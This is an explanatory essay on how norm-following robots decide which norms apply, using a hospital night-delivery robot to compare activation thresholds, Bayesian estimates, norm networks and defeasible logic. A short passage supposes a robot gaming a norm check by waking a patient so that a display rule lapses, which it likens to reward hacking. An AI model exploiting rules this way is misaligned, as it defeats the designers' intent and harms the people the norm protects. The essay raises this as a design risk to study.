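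A second difficulty is that normal retrieval starts with a request. *Spontaneous Retrieval from Long-Term Memory for a Cognitive Architecture* points out that the agent must therefore know when to search its memory and what to search for. A robot that doesn't realise that sleeping people call for special behaviour won't request norms about them. ACT-R has an option for spontaneous retrieval, which retrieves the most active chunk without a request if its activation passes a threshold and no other retrieval is in progress. Norm retrieval needs to work something like this by default.

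The robot's reasoning also can't inspect activation values in either architecture. If a nurse asked the robot why it was whispering, it could name the norm but couldn't say that the norm had barely passed the threshold. Laird suggests that an architecture could make a retrieved item's activation available as a sign of confidence. The robot could then ask a person about a norm that had barely passed the threshold.

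### How Soar spreads activation

Soar, the architecture Laird develops, is meant mainly for building capable AI agents, while ACT-R is meant mainly for modelling people. In ACT-R, activation starts from the values in a fixed set of short-term stores, called buffers, and spreads one step to the chunks that share those values. In Soar, activation starts from long-term chunks that are also in working memory and spreads to the chunks they contain as values. It can continue for several steps, and a parameter controls how far it goes.

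For example, suppose the record for a bed lists its patient, the patient's record lists his state as sleep, and the record for sleep lists the norm "speak softly". In Soar, activation can spread from the bed to the norm in three steps. An ACT-R robot would need "sleep" itself in a buffer for activation to spread to the norm. Because activation can spread further in Soar, the designer doesn't have to link every object directly to every norm. But the patient's record may also list tomorrow's operation, and the record for operations may list the norm of wearing a sterile gown. A robot that is only delivering water might then activate that norm too.

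Soar's working memory has no fixed size, so it can hold everything the robot detects in a cluttered room. With ACT-R, the designer has to decide which cues to put in the buffers. In both architectures, the norm's record has to include its context. *Semantic Memory*, a chapter of the Soar manual, describes semantic memory as holding general facts that are independent of any specific context, but whether "speak softly" applies depends on the context.

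### A hospital room at night

The following example is invented and much simpler than ACT-R, with no base level, mismatch penalty or noise. A robot enters a patient's room at night to deliver water. The designer has linked four cues to the norm "speak softly": a bed, dim light, closed eyes and a late hour. Each cue the robot detects adds 0.25 to the norm's activation, and the threshold is 0.6.

If the robot detects all four cues, the norm's activation is 1.0 and the robot lowers its voice. If the patient has turned towards the wall and the robot can't see his eyes, the other three cues give 0.75, so the norm still becomes active. A conditional rule that required all four conditions would fail, and the robot would announce the water at full volume. If the robot detects only two cues, the activation is 0.5 and the norm stays inactive.

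The fixed weight of 0.25 departs from ACT-R, which divides attention among the cues that are present. In ACT-R, if every link had a strength of 1, three relevant cues would each get a third of the attention and total 1.0, but a bed alone would also total 1.0. Irrelevant objects would lower the total. If a chair, a window and a vase were in view along with all four relevant cues, each cue would get one seventh, and the relevant ones would total only 0.57. The norm would then stay inactive although the robot had detected everything it needed. Fixing the weights in advance is better for norms because a bed then counts for the same amount in a bare room and a cluttered one.

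With human-like noise (s = 0.4), the norm would become active 73% of the time with all four cues, 59% with three and 44% with two. The robot would then wake about one sleeping patient in four even when it had detected every cue.

Tolerating missing cues can also activate the norm in the wrong context. Four cues can be present or absent in 16 combinations. The strict rule accepts one of them, and the threshold of 0.6 accepts five. If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.45 so that the robot also speaks softly to a patient napping in daylight, two cues are enough and the norm accepts 11 combinations. One of these is a late hour and dim light without a bed or closed eyes, which would include a radiologist reading scans in a dark office, who may not hear a robot that whispers.

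Some similar rooms pass even the original threshold. At night, a storeroom for spare beds has a bed, dim light and a late hour. It scores 0.75, the same as the scene with the sleeping patient whose eyes are hidden, so no threshold can separate the two. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* gives an example of how shared features cause this confusion. "The canary is a yellow bird" and "the lemon is a yellow fruit" are both linked to "yellow", so thinking of one passes some activation to the other. The designer of the hospital robot needs another cue that the two rooms don't share, such as the sound of breathing.

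### Unequal cues and an empty bed

The four cues are not equally informative. Closed eyes are much better evidence of sleep than a late hour, so the designer might give closed eyes 0.45, the bed 0.25, and dim light and the late hour 0.15 each. The total is still 1.0 and the threshold 0.6:

| Scene | Cues detected | Should the robot speak softly? | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
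| Sleeping patient at night, face visible | All four | Yes | 1.0, active | 1.0, active |
| Sleeping patient at night, face hidden | Bed, dim light, late hour | Yes | 0.75, active | 0.55, inactive |
| Patient napping in daylight | Bed, closed eyes | Yes | 0.5, inactive | 0.70, active |
| Radiologist in a dark office at night | Dim light, late hour | No | 0.5, inactive | 0.30, inactive |
| Storeroom with spare beds at night | Bed, dim light, late hour | No | 0.75, active | 0.55, inactive |

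The new weights correct the robot's behaviour towards the napping patient and in the storeroom, but they make the norm depend so much on closed eyes that the robot wakes the patient whose face it can't see. With either set of weights, the storeroom and the hidden face get the same score, so the robot must get one of them wrong. Most people would accept some whispering in storerooms to avoid waking patients.

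The sum is also the same whether the robot couldn't observe a cue or saw that it was absent. The closed-eyes cue adds nothing when the patient's eyes are hidden or when the patient is looking straight at the robot. The designer can separate these cases by subtracting from the sum when the robot clearly sees the opposite of a cue. If open eyes subtract 0.25, the equal weights give 0.75 when the patient's eyes are hidden and 0.5 when the patient is awake and looking at the robot.

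In some cases, one missing cue should be enough to stop a norm from activating. If the bed is empty, the robot still detects a bed, dim light and a late hour, so activation is 0.75 and it speaks softly even though there is nobody to wake. That is harmless if the patient is at the toilet, but if he has fallen behind the bed, the robot needs to call for help loudly.

ACT-R's default mismatch penalty would solve this problem. If a request listed an empty bed, a norm for occupied beds would lose 1 point and fall from 0.75 to −0.25. But the default also subtracts 1 point for every other mismatch. If a nurse had left a ceiling light on, the occupied bed, closed eyes and late hour would contribute 0.75, but the light would reduce the total to −0.25, and the norm would fail to activate even though the patient was asleep. The designer would have to set a smaller penalty for the light.

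A large negative weight also has to outweigh every cue that anyone adds later. If someone links the norm to a drip, a chart, a call button and slippers, each with a weight of 0.25, its activation in the room with the empty bed rises from −0.25 to 0.75, and the robot whispers again. It is safer to make an occupied bed a required condition and test it separately after activation. The robot should reject the norm only when it has good evidence that every bed in the room is empty, because a patient under a heap of blankets is easy to overlook.

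### Estimating the probability of the context

The robot can estimate the probability that someone is asleep in the room instead of adding up arbitrary weights. Malle and colleagues think people recognise contexts in roughly this way.

Bayes' rule shows how such an estimate works. The robot starts with the odds that a room it enters at any hour has a sleeping patient in it. For each cue, it multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the cue is in rooms with a sleeping patient than in other rooms. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the ratios are 2 for a bed, 4 for dim light, 3 for a late hour and 10 for closed eyes. With all four cues:

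0.25 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 60

Odds of 60 to 1 are a probability of 98%. If the patient's face is hidden, the robot leaves out the last ratio and gets odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. If it sees that his eyes are open, it multiplies those odds by the ratio for open eyes, which might be 1/50, and the probability falls to 11%. The robot therefore needs no extra rule to treat hidden eyes differently from open ones.

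A probability also helps the designer choose the threshold. If waking a patient is four times as bad as whispering needlessly, the robot should whisper whenever the probability of a sleeping patient is above 1 in 5. The designer can't do this calculation with an activation of 0.75 without knowing how often the norm applies at that level.

The two methods are closely related, because multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms. A designer could use those logarithms as the weights of the links and the log of the starting odds as the base level, which Anderson et al. also meant to track log odds. With the threshold at 0 and s at 1, ACT-R's retrieval equation is the formula that converts log odds into a probability. The additive method usually lacks a sensible source for its weights and a weight for cues observed to be absent.

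This simple form of Bayes' rule assumes that the cues are independent within each type of room, but these cues are not. Hospital rooms are dim largely because it is late. If dim light is only 1.5 times as common with sleeping patients after the robot accounts for the hour, its estimate when the face is hidden falls from 86% to 69%. The equal weights have the same fault, since they give 0.5 for two cues that carry nearly the same information.

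To estimate the ratios, a hospital could record what its robots detect in a few hundred rooms and have nurses note who was asleep. If a designer guesses the ratios instead, the result will look like a probability but be no more trustworthy than the weights of 0.25.

### Fuzzy norms in SONAR

SONAR, the robot architecture that Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad published in 2024, deals with a different kind of imperfect evidence. A robot may measure its distance to a person precisely but still be unable to tell whether that distance counts as close. In fuzzy logic, a distance of 2 metres can be "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2. SONAR uses such degrees to interpret a situation, for example as sociable, and to adjust the volume, pitch and speed of the robot's speech. It can also learn what a community means by a term. If the robot's norm is to keep a medium distance, SONAR shifts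 its definition of "medium" towards the average distance it observes.

SONAR represents obligations and prohibitions more strictly. Each has a list of conditions, a label for its type, and an action or goal. The greeting norm, for example, applies only when a person is at a social distance, the situation is social and the robot hasn't greeted the person yet. All the conditions have to hold, so a missing cue can keep a norm from activating even with fuzzy degrees.

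In the December 2022 evaluation, 25 volunteers at Delft University of Technology each talked to a small humanoid robot called Nao under two control programs, for up to ten minutes each. One program was SONAR, and the other was SONAR with its norms and social rules switched off, which left a chatbot with basic movements. The volunteers greeted the robot, played a captain, told it a secret, paid attention to an object and said goodbye. The robot failed to greet one volunteer because its vision software didn't detect the person and the distance at the same time. It might have greeted that volunteer if it had added up the cues and compared the total with a threshold.

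The captain task shows the opposite error. The robot was supposed to become more formal when a volunteer put on a captain's hat, and it did in every session. But its rule required only that a hat be visible, so it sometimes became formal when it detected the hat on the table. Its accuracy on this task was 69%, counting behaviour at the wrong moment as an error. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad propose that the robot should also check whether someone is wearing the hat.

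Across the five tasks, the robot's average accuracy was 63% and its success rate 77%. It did worst at noticing which object a person was looking at, where it succeeded about half the time. Volunteers rated its behaviour as more appropriate than the chatbot's, and they enjoyed the conversation more. Their ratings of how well the two robots understood social cues did not differ significantly. The ratings don't isolate the effect of the norms, because SONAR also started conversations and asked questions, which the chatbot did not. The normative reasoning added little delay on average. The robot took 1.87 seconds to reply, compared with 1.53 for the chatbot, although some replies took much longer.

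The main reasoning component had only 16 norms and behaviour rules, and the designers had developed them for these five tasks so that they wouldn't conflict. The experiment therefore tested whether the robot could detect the conditions of a few norms, not whether it could pick the right ones from a large norm base.

A designer can combine fuzzy degrees with activation by multiplying each cue's weight by the degree to which the cue is present. Suppose the hospital robot can't see the patient's eyes, and the bed and the late hour contribute 0.5. If the light is dim to a degree of 0.6, it adds 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which brings the total to 0.65 and activates the norm. If a reading lamp reduces the degree to 0.3, the total is only 0.575 and the robot speaks normally. A small change in brightness can still change the robot's behaviour, but the designer no longer has to choose one exact level at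 which a room becomes dim.

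## How links between norms activate rules that do not apply

In the hospital example so far, activation passes only from cues to norms. A designer can also link norms to each other, so that one active norm raises the activation of the norms linked to it. This helps when the robot doesn't detect a linked norm's own cues. For example, a robot that enters a patient's room at night with its screen at full brightness may wake the patient, but no cue in the room specifically activates "dim your display". If "speak softly" is already active, a link from it can activate the display norm.

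Links between norms also save the designer work. Suppose that 20 norms apply around sleeping patients and that four cues indicate sleep. Linking every cue to every norm takes 80 links, but linking the four cues to "speak softly", and "speak softly" to the other 19 norms, takes only 23. If the hospital later buys a sensor that detects slow breathing, the designer adds one link instead of 20. But if the robot is wrong about whether "speak softly" applies, it can be wrong about the other 19 norms too.

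### The proposed network

In 2019, Malle and colleagues suggested that human norms form a network, and that a robot's norms could too. Each node is an instruction to act and the strength of that demand. Each link represents the probability that two norms are active in the same context. The core contains the norms that are most important or that most people share, and weaker norms are at the periphery.

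Malle and colleagues also expect the network of norms to be a "small world". In such a network, each norm links to only a few others, mostly within its own dense cluster, but a few norms connect the clusters, so short paths run between them. "Speak softly" could be one of these connecting norms, since it applies in libraries, chapels and hospital wards. Networks of word meanings are also small worlds, but Malle and colleagues expect norm networks to be sparser and more clustered because norms are so specific to their contexts.

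"Probability of co-activation" can mean the probability that two norms are both active, or the probability that one is active given that the other is. If the norms of scrubbing and wearing a sterile gown are active together in one situation out of 100, and never separately, the first probability is 0.01 and the second is 1. A robot that has recognised one norm needs the second probability to find the norms that accompany it. This probability can also depend on which norm is given. "Clean your hands" might always be active when the scrubbing norm is, even though few situations that call for clean hands also call for scrubbing.

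The evidence for this structure is thin, and Malle and colleagues call it a plausible hypothesis. In their preliminary research, the prescriptions people named for a picture of a library clustered into a network of this kind, but a network drawn from one context can't show how contexts connect. People also tended to name widely shared norms first, as they would if these norms formed a core. In Malle and colleagues' 2021 experiments, however, the correlation between a norm's position in people's answers and the share of people who named it was only −0.26. Strong norms might also come to mind first even if norms weren't linked.

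In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) tested more directly whether reminding people of one norm activates others close to it in meaning, as it should if norms form a network. They first had students rate how close various norms were to the norm against littering, from 1 (identical) to 9 (unrelated). They then put handbills with different messages on the windscreens of 259 visitors' cars in a public library car park and recorded who dropped the handbills on the ground.

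| Message on the handbill | Rated distance from the norm against littering | Visitors who littered |
|---|---|---|
| Do not litter | Same norm | 10% |
| Recycle | 3.57 | 15% |
| Turn off unnecessary lights | 5.74 | 18% |
| Remember that your vote counts | 7.12 | 22% |
| Visit your local art museum | No norm in the message | 25% |

The upward trend is statistically significant, but only the first and last messages differ significantly from each other. The difference between the recycling and lighting groups is about one person. The recycling result also has a simpler explanation, since someone who has just read a request to recycle has a good reason to keep the paper. Cialdini and colleagues had no practical way to check what their visitors were thinking. They also chose the norms by similarity of meaning, not by how often the norms apply together.

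Joly and colleagues reported that environments such as libraries and restaurants raised the importance of even unrelated norms. This would be evidence that activation spreads widely, but Stapel co-authored the work, so it can't support the hypothesis. Aarts and Dijksterhuis studied links from places to norms, not between norms.

Human norms may also have no direct links and merely share the same cues. In that case, people manage without the links a designer would add to a robot. The designer therefore has to justify adding them by how well they work.

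### A library rule on the ward

For the robot delivering water at night, each of the four cues still adds 0.25 to "speak softly", and the threshold is 0.6. Suppose the robot also has two links from "speak softly", each with a weight of 0.9. One leads to "dim your display", which applies here. The other leads to "never use the loudspeaker", which the robot learned while working in libraries. Each linked norm receives the activation of "speak softly" multiplied by the link's weight. A norm passes on activation only while it is active.

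| Cues detected | "Speak softly" | Each linked norm | Each linked norm, with the spread halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1.0, active | 0.9, active | 0.45, inactive |
| Three | 0.75, active | 0.675, active | 0.34, inactive |
| Two | 0.5, inactive | 0, inactive | 0, inactive |

On most nights nobody notices the ban on the loudspeaker, because the robot has no reason to use it. Then a patient falls on the way to the toilet, and "call for help" becomes a goal. The nurses are at the far end of the corridor, so the robot can reach them only over the loudspeaker. But it still detects a bed, dim light and a late hour, so the ban has an activation of 0.675 and blocks the goal, and the robot does not call out. The designer had foreseen that calling for help would conflict with speaking softly and had given the call priority, but had not thought to make the same exception to the loudspeaker ban,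 because it is a library rule.

After the accident, the designer might halve the spread of activation between norms. This removes the ban, but it also removes "dim your display", so the robot starts waking patients with its screen. A milder reduction doesn't separate the two norms either. If the designer multiplies the spread by a factor s, the linked norms pass the threshold with four cues when s is at least 0.67, and with three cues when s is at least 0.89. The factor determines how many cues the robot needs before it adds the linked norms, but both norms always have the same activation because their links have equal weight. Raising the threshold has the same limitation.

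Unequal weights would help a little. If the link to the ban had a weight of 0.7 and the factor were 0.75, four cues would give 0.675 for the display norm and 0.525 for the ban, which is the right result. With three cues, however, the display norm would fall to 0.51 and the robot would miss it.

The two links can easily end up with equal weights if the robot learns them by counting. Suppose it has recorded 100 situations in which "speak softly" applied, 90 of them in libraries and ten on wards:

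| Norm that also applied | Libraries (90) | Wards (10) | All situations (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim your display | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Never use the loudspeaker | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Both norms accompanied "speak softly" in 90% of all situations, so both links get a weight of 0.9. On the wards alone, the figure is 100% for the first norm and 0% for the second. By storing only one average for each link, the robot lost the information it needed to tell the two norms apart.

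### Five causes and their signs

The loudspeaker ban became active because two norms often apply together in another context. Activation can then spread from the ban to other norms. In libraries, the ban might have a link of 0.9 to "do not bring in drinks". When the robot detects all four cues, the drinks norm receives an activation of 0.81, and the robot refuses to carry the water into the patient's room. If every link has a weight of 0.9, activation that starts at 1.0 is still 0.66 after four links and falls below the threshold only at the fifth. In a small-world network, activation could reach norms from many other contexts within four links.

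Similarity of meaning can also produce false links. Malle and colleagues give the example of tables and chairs, which are closely linked in memory for word meanings but have different norms. People shouldn't sit on the table or eat off the chair. A designer who fills gaps in the network from a database of word associations would import such links. "Bring the patient water" is close in meaning to "bring the patient food", but following the second norm could endanger a patient who can't swallow solids.

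A norm can become active through weak links from many other norms. Suppose that "greet everyone in the room" has accompanied each of eight other norms only one time in ten, so each link has a weight of 0.1. If all eight norms have an activation of 0.9, they contribute 8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.72, and the robot greets a sleeping patient. Adding the contributions makes eight pieces of weak evidence look like strong evidence. ACT-R's fan rule would not reliably prevent this, because it weakens links from a well-connected item, not links to it.

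Activation can also remain from the previous room if the program lets it fade gradually. Suppose "speak softly" is at 1.0 when the robot leaves a patient's room, and this activation halves every minute. The dim light in the corridor adds 0.25, so the total is 0.75 after one minute and falls below the 0.6 threshold after about a minute and a half. Until then, the robot whispers directions to visitors, including those who are hard of hearing. But if the program removed the leftover activation entirely, the robot might raise its voice whenever its camera briefly lost sight of the bed.

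Finally, norms can reinforce each other in a loop. Suppose that the designer adds a link of 0.9 from "dim your display" back to "speak softly", and that the program recalculates activation several times a second. If the cues contribute c, and S is the activation at which "speak softly" settles, then:

S = c + 0.9 × 0.9 × S

S = c / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3c

With three cues, "speak softly" rises from 0.75 to about 3.9, although the robot has observed nothing new. When the robot moves into the dim corridor, c falls to 0.25, but the activation settles at about 1.3. Both norms stay active as long as the light is dim. Without the loop, a single cue could not keep them active. If the two weights multiplied to 1 or more, activation would grow without limit.

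All five faults can cause the same behavior, such as whispering when the robot should speak up. To tell them apart, an engineer needs a log that records each change in a norm's activation, when it happened, and which cue or link caused it. The log also has to record the situations from which the robot learned each link.

| Cause | Sign in the log |
|---|---|
| Co-occurrence in another context | One strong link, or a chain of them, supplies the activation, and the situations behind its weight come mostly from other contexts |
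| Similarity of meaning | The linked norms share words or topics, but the log contains few or no situations in which both applied |
| Highly connected norm | Many small contributions add up, none of them enough alone, and the norm appears in rooms of very different kinds |
| Activation left over | Activation is above what the present cues and links supply when the robot enters, then falls while the cues stay the same |
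| Self-reinforcing loop | Activation rises or stays high without new cues, and the same norms contribute to each other in turn |

A false activation can have more than one cause. For instance, a library link might activate the loudspeaker ban, and a loop might then keep it active in the next room.

The robot tests described so far provide evidence that a cue can activate the wrong norm, but not that a link between norms can. In the test by Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, the captain's hat triggered the formal behaviour, and the simulated learner at the boardroom door went wrong because it was unsure of its context. For robots, the five causes are therefore predictions. Highly connected norms, leftover activation and loops follow from the arithmetic of a particular design. A designer can prevent leftover activation by clearing it, and loops by letting links run in only one direction. The first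 two causes have some support from research on human memory.

### False memories of words

People can recall a word they never heard if they have heard enough words associated with it. *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) demonstrated this with lists such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", whose words all relate to "sleep", a word not on the list.

In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words. After each list, they wrote down the words they remembered, and they were told not to guess. They wrote the missing word for 40% of the lists, and some other word they hadn't heard for only 14%. On a later recognition test, they said they had heard 84% of the missing words, 86% of the words that were on the lists, and 2% of unrelated words. In the second experiment, 30 students heard 16 longer lists and recalled words from eight of them. They wrote the missing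 word for 55% of those eight lists, and recalled 47% of the words from the middle of a list.

One explanation is that each word passes some activation to "sleep", which people then mistake for a memory of hearing it. James Deese, who devised the method in 1959, found a correlation of 0.87 between how often people falsely recalled a list's missing word and how often the listed words made other people think of it. The direction of the links mattered. For some lists, the missing word brought the listed words to mind, but they did not bring it to mind. One of these, the list for "butterfly", produced no false recall. Similarly, a robot's risk of wrongly activating the loudspeaker ban would depend on the links that lead to the ban, not on those that lead away from it.

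False recognition also increases with the number of associated words studied. Roediger and McDermott cite an experiment in which it rose from about 8% when people had studied no words from a category to about 35% when they had studied five. We would expect this if the words' contributions add up, as contributions do for a highly connected norm.

Knott, Dewhurst and Howe (2012), in *What Factors Underlie Associative and Categorical Memory Illusions?*, found more false memories when the studied words had strong links to the missing word but weak links to one another. This result fits the simple model less well, because in a network that only adds up activation, links among the studied words would make them all more active, and they would pass more activation to the missing word. One possible explanation is that people remember a well-connected list better, so they can more easily tell that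 the missing word wasn't on it.

That explanation assumes that people check what comes to mind. *The modality effect in false recognition* describes one such check, in which people reject a word because they have no distinctive memory of encountering it. A false memory then occurs only if a word is activated and the person fails to reject it. One of Roediger and McDermott's students noticed that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a missing word, and she never wrote one down. They replaced her results with another student's. One case proves little, but hers suggests that knowing about a misleading association can help a person discount it.

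People also seem to need more time to reject norms than to accept them. In the 2021 recognition task, they took 1.55 seconds on average to reject a norm from another scene and 1.24 seconds to accept one from the scene in front of them. The difference could reflect an extra check, although people may simply be slower to say no than yes.

Roediger and McDermott's experiments support the prediction that links can activate items without direct evidence. However, the rates of 40% and 55% can't be used to estimate how often ordinary links would mislead a robot, because the lists were deliberately chosen as likely to mislead people. Roediger and McDermott also note that people might recognise the missing word because it fits the general theme of the list, which doesn't require activation to spread from word to word. The biggest difference from robots is that recalling a word that wasn't on the list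 is always a mistake, whereas a norm can apply even if the robot has seen none of its cues. The purpose of the links is to find such norms.

### Which errors do the most harm

People usually notice a false prescription because it makes the robot do something. If a library link activates "return books to the shelves", the robot may take a novel from a patient's bedside table. The patient can complain and a nurse can bring the book back. But visible errors can still cause harm. In the earlier example, the patient could choke on the food before anyone intervenes.

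A false prohibition is harder to notice because it makes the robot do nothing. The loudspeaker ban could be active every night for a year without affecting anyone, until the robot needs to call for help. Even then, a nurse might assume the loudspeaker was broken. Testing the robot on ordinary deliveries wouldn't reveal the fault either.

A robot that misses a norm loses a goal or a restraint. Olson warns that healthcare robots could commit murder because they don't understand how their actions affect human well-being. Missing a serious prohibition is often worse than activating one that doesn't apply, unless the activated prohibition stops the robot from rescuing someone. On the ward, failing to call for help is a much larger error than failing to dim the display.

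Counting errors would hide this difference. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 night visits, a patient falls during one of them, and a bright display wakes one patient in 20. If the designer keeps both links, a prohibition is falsely active on all 1,000 visits but does harm only on the visit when the patient falls. If the designer removes both, the robot misses the display norm on all 1,000 visits and wakes 50 patients. The number of errors is the same, so the choice depends on whether one unanswered fall is worse than 50 interrupted nights. Most people would say the fall is worse and would remove the links.

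The answer could change with a different false prohibition. A library ban on taking photographs would barely hinder a robot that only delivers water, so accepting the ban would be worthwhile to keep 50 patients undisturbed. The type of norm therefore doesn't determine which errors are worst. A designer with limited time should first examine the links that lead to bans on actions needed in an emergency, such as calling for help, opening a door or switching on a light. Removing such a link also removes its benefits where the ban does apply. A separate check that rejects the ban when the robot is on the ward would allow the robot to keep the link.

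## Checking activated norms before they govern action

A robot can make such a check if it treats activation as a proposal. Passing the threshold then only puts a norm on a list of candidates. In a second stage, the applicability check, the robot tests whether each candidate's own conditions hold, and it passes only the norms that survive to its planner. On the ward at night, with all four cues detected, the check works like this:

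| Candidate | Activation | Condition in its record | What the robot finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak softly | 1.0 | Someone is asleep nearby | A patient in bed with closed eyes | Accept |
| Dim your display | 0.9 | Someone is asleep nearby | The same patient | Accept |
| Never use the loudspeaker | 0.9 | The robot is in a library | Its map places it on a ward | Reject |

The check uses the robot's position on the map, which played no part in activating the norms, so it can separate the display norm from the loudspeaker ban when no threshold could. With the ban removed, it can't block the call for help if the patient falls.

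The check is most useful for norms activated through links to other norms. "Speak softly" reached the threshold on evidence of a sleeping patient, so checking for one mostly repeats the first stage. The ban received all its activation from another norm, so the check is the robot's first test of the ban itself. The robot should also check a norm before letting it activate others. Otherwise, the ban could activate "do not bring in drinks" before the check rejects it.

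The check can't restore a norm that never became active, but it makes false activations less harmful, so the designer can set a lower threshold. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.45, "speak softly" becomes active both for the patient napping in daylight and for the radiologist in the dark office. The check keeps the norm for the patient and rejects it for the radiologist, who is awake.

Some existing systems have a comparable stage. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a "normative supervisor", a separate program that translates the agent's surroundings and norms into logic, works out which actions comply, and removes the rest. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), puts the test after the action. A norm is active if its condition holds. If the agent isn't complying with an active norm,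 the program looks for an exception and reports a violation only if it finds none. Testing after the action suits training in simulation, but a robot on a ward needs the result before it acts. Both systems show that a program can test a norm's conditions. Neither finds its candidate norms by spreading activation, so they don't show how many of a norm network's errors the test would catch.

### What the check costs

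The check needs stored conditions for each norm. The tuple format already has an entry for the context, so a robot that learned the loudspeaker ban in libraries could use "library" as the condition. But a norm may also apply outside the places where the robot learned it. The hospital chapel probably has the same ban, and the check would wrongly reject the norm there. None of the robot's 100 recorded situations was in a chapel, so they can't show whether the ban applies there. A wider condition, such as "a place people visit for quiet", would include the chapel, but it would be harder for the robot to test and might also include the ward.

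Testing a norm's conditions also takes time. The robot can tell immediately from its map whether it is in a library, and it can use that result for every norm that depends on the place. But to find out whether someone is asleep, it may have to turn its camera or stop and listen. If it took half a second to test each of 20 candidate norms, the robot would stand in the doorway for ten seconds. The designer can reduce the delay by having the robot test a prohibition only when it considers the forbidden action. For actions needed in an emergency, it is better to test on arrival, when there is time.

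The check does the most harm when it requires too much. If the record for "speak softly" requires all four cues, the check rejects the norm when the patient's face is hidden, even though the norm activated without that cue, and the robot wakes him. The record should therefore contain only what the norm depends on. For "speak softly", that is a sleeping person, since the dim light and the hour are only evidence that someone is asleep.

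The check also needs a third result, "unknown", for conditions that the robot can't test. When the patient's face is hidden, the robot can use the estimate from the earlier example, which gave an 86% probability that someone was asleep. Whispering was worthwhile at 20%, so the robot keeps the norm. But it shouldn't keep every norm whose conditions are unknown. If the robot doesn't know whether it is in a library, it should drop the loudspeaker ban, because wrongly keeping the ban might lead to a death, while wrongly dropping it would disturb some readers.

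A robot that plans ahead could also exploit the check. "Dim your display" applies only while someone is asleep, so a robot that needs a bright screen could wake the patient first. A separate norm against waking patients would rule out this workaround. Alcaraz calls gaming norms "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without doing what the designer wanted.

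### Inhibition, context-bound links and decay

The designer could instead try to keep the ban from becoming active by adding an inhibitory link, which has a negative weight, so that one active norm lowers the activation of another. Suppose the norm "call for help" has a link of weight −0.9 to the loudspeaker ban. When the patient falls and "call for help" reaches an activation of 1.0, the ban's activation drops from 0.675 to −0.225, and the robot can use the loudspeaker. This requires no stored conditions or further perception.

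However, the designer has to foresee a conflict to add an inhibitory link for it, and the accident happened because the designer hadn't foreseen this one. A base of 1,000 norms has 499,500 pairs to check for conflicts. An inhibitory link can also remove a norm that does apply. In a library, the robot might mistake a reader kneeling at the bottom shelf for someone who has fallen. The wrongly activated "call for help" norm would then switch off the ban on using the loudspeaker, even though the ban still applies.

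A context-bound link has a separate weight for each context. Based on the robot's records, the link to the ban would get a weight of 1 in libraries and 0 on wards, and the link to the display norm would get 0.89 in libraries and 1 on wards. Using separate weights corrects the cause of the error. In their 2020 methodology, Malle and colleagues separate contexts even more strictly by giving each context's norm set its own Markov decision process, so the ward's model wouldn't include the library's norms.

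Separate weights require more data, because the robot has to learn each context's links from that context alone. The robot has only ten ward situations to learn from. If a norm accompanied "speak softly" in one ward situation in five, there would still be an 11% chance of not seeing that norm in ten situations. The robot also has to know where it is to use the right links. If it mistakes the ward for a library, the ban gets its full weight, and a check that uses the same mistaken label will accept it. The check should therefore use separate evidence of location, such as the map.

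Decay on leaving a room clears leftover activation, but it doesn't stop "speak softly" from activating the loudspeaker ban again in every patient's room. Decay can also erase norms that should still apply after the robot leaves. For example, a robot that has touched an infectious patient has to clean its gripper before it reaches the next patient, so that norm must stay active when the robot leaves the room.

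### Exceptions with priorities

Another remedy is to let the ban become active and write exceptions to it. Defeasible deontic logic is a logic of duties and permissions whose rules hold unless something defeats them. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, give two rules for a park:

- r₁: Park, Vehicle ⇒ must not enter
- r₂: Park, Emergency ⇒ must enter

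To derive a duty, the program must first find a rule for it whose conditions are all known facts. It then checks every rule for the opposite conclusion. The duty follows only if each opposing rule has a condition that is not a known fact or is overridden by a stronger rule supporting the duty.

An ice-cream van meets the conditions of r₁ but not of r₂, so it must stay out. An ambulance on an emergency call meets the conditions of both. Governatori and colleagues don't rank the two rules, and without a ranking neither conclusion follows. The ambulance may enter, but only in the weak sense that the program can't derive a ban. If the designer ranks r₂ above r₁, the calculation has a definite result:

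1. r₂ applies and supports entering.
2. r₁ also applies and opposes it, but r₂ is stronger, so the ambulance must enter.
3. The ban doesn't follow from r₁, because r₁ isn't stronger than r₂.

For the hospital robot, the designer could write an exception that applies when a patient has fallen. The exception should allow the robot to use the loudspeaker without requiring it, so that the robot can still press the call button by the bed instead. Governatori and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ban on U-turns at traffic lights that doesn't apply where a sign permits them. If the exception were a duty that outranked the ban, every driver who saw the sign would have to make a U-turn. The designer can avoid this problem by writing the exception as a permission or as a "defeater", a rule that can block a conclusion but not establish one.

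Exceptions can have exceptions. In an example by Alcaraz, cars must not stop on the road, but a taxi may. The taxi loses this exemption if it is out of service, a parking space is nearby, or the road is high-speed. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) notes that defeasible logic can represent these nested exceptions naturally.

The computation is fast, since Governatori and colleagues show that its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. Writing the exceptions takes much more work. The library ban would need separate exceptions for wards, kitchens, car parks and so on, although a single condition could replace them all. Alcaraz considers finding exceptions by hand a serious limit on the approach and proposes an algorithm that extracts them from data.

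The robot also needs a way to rank the rules. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) lists three common principles: prefer the most specific norm, the most recent one, or the one from the highest authority. These principles can favor different norms. Suppose the hospital's director forbids loudspeakers at night, and a junior nurse later tells the robot to use its loudspeaker if a patient falls. The nurse's instruction is more specific and more recent, but the director has more authority.

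In both the logic of Governatori and colleagues and Alcaraz's program, a norm lapses if the ranking doesn't settle its conflict with another norm. That may be acceptable for the loudspeaker, but a robot shouldn't photograph patients just because two rules about photography are tied.

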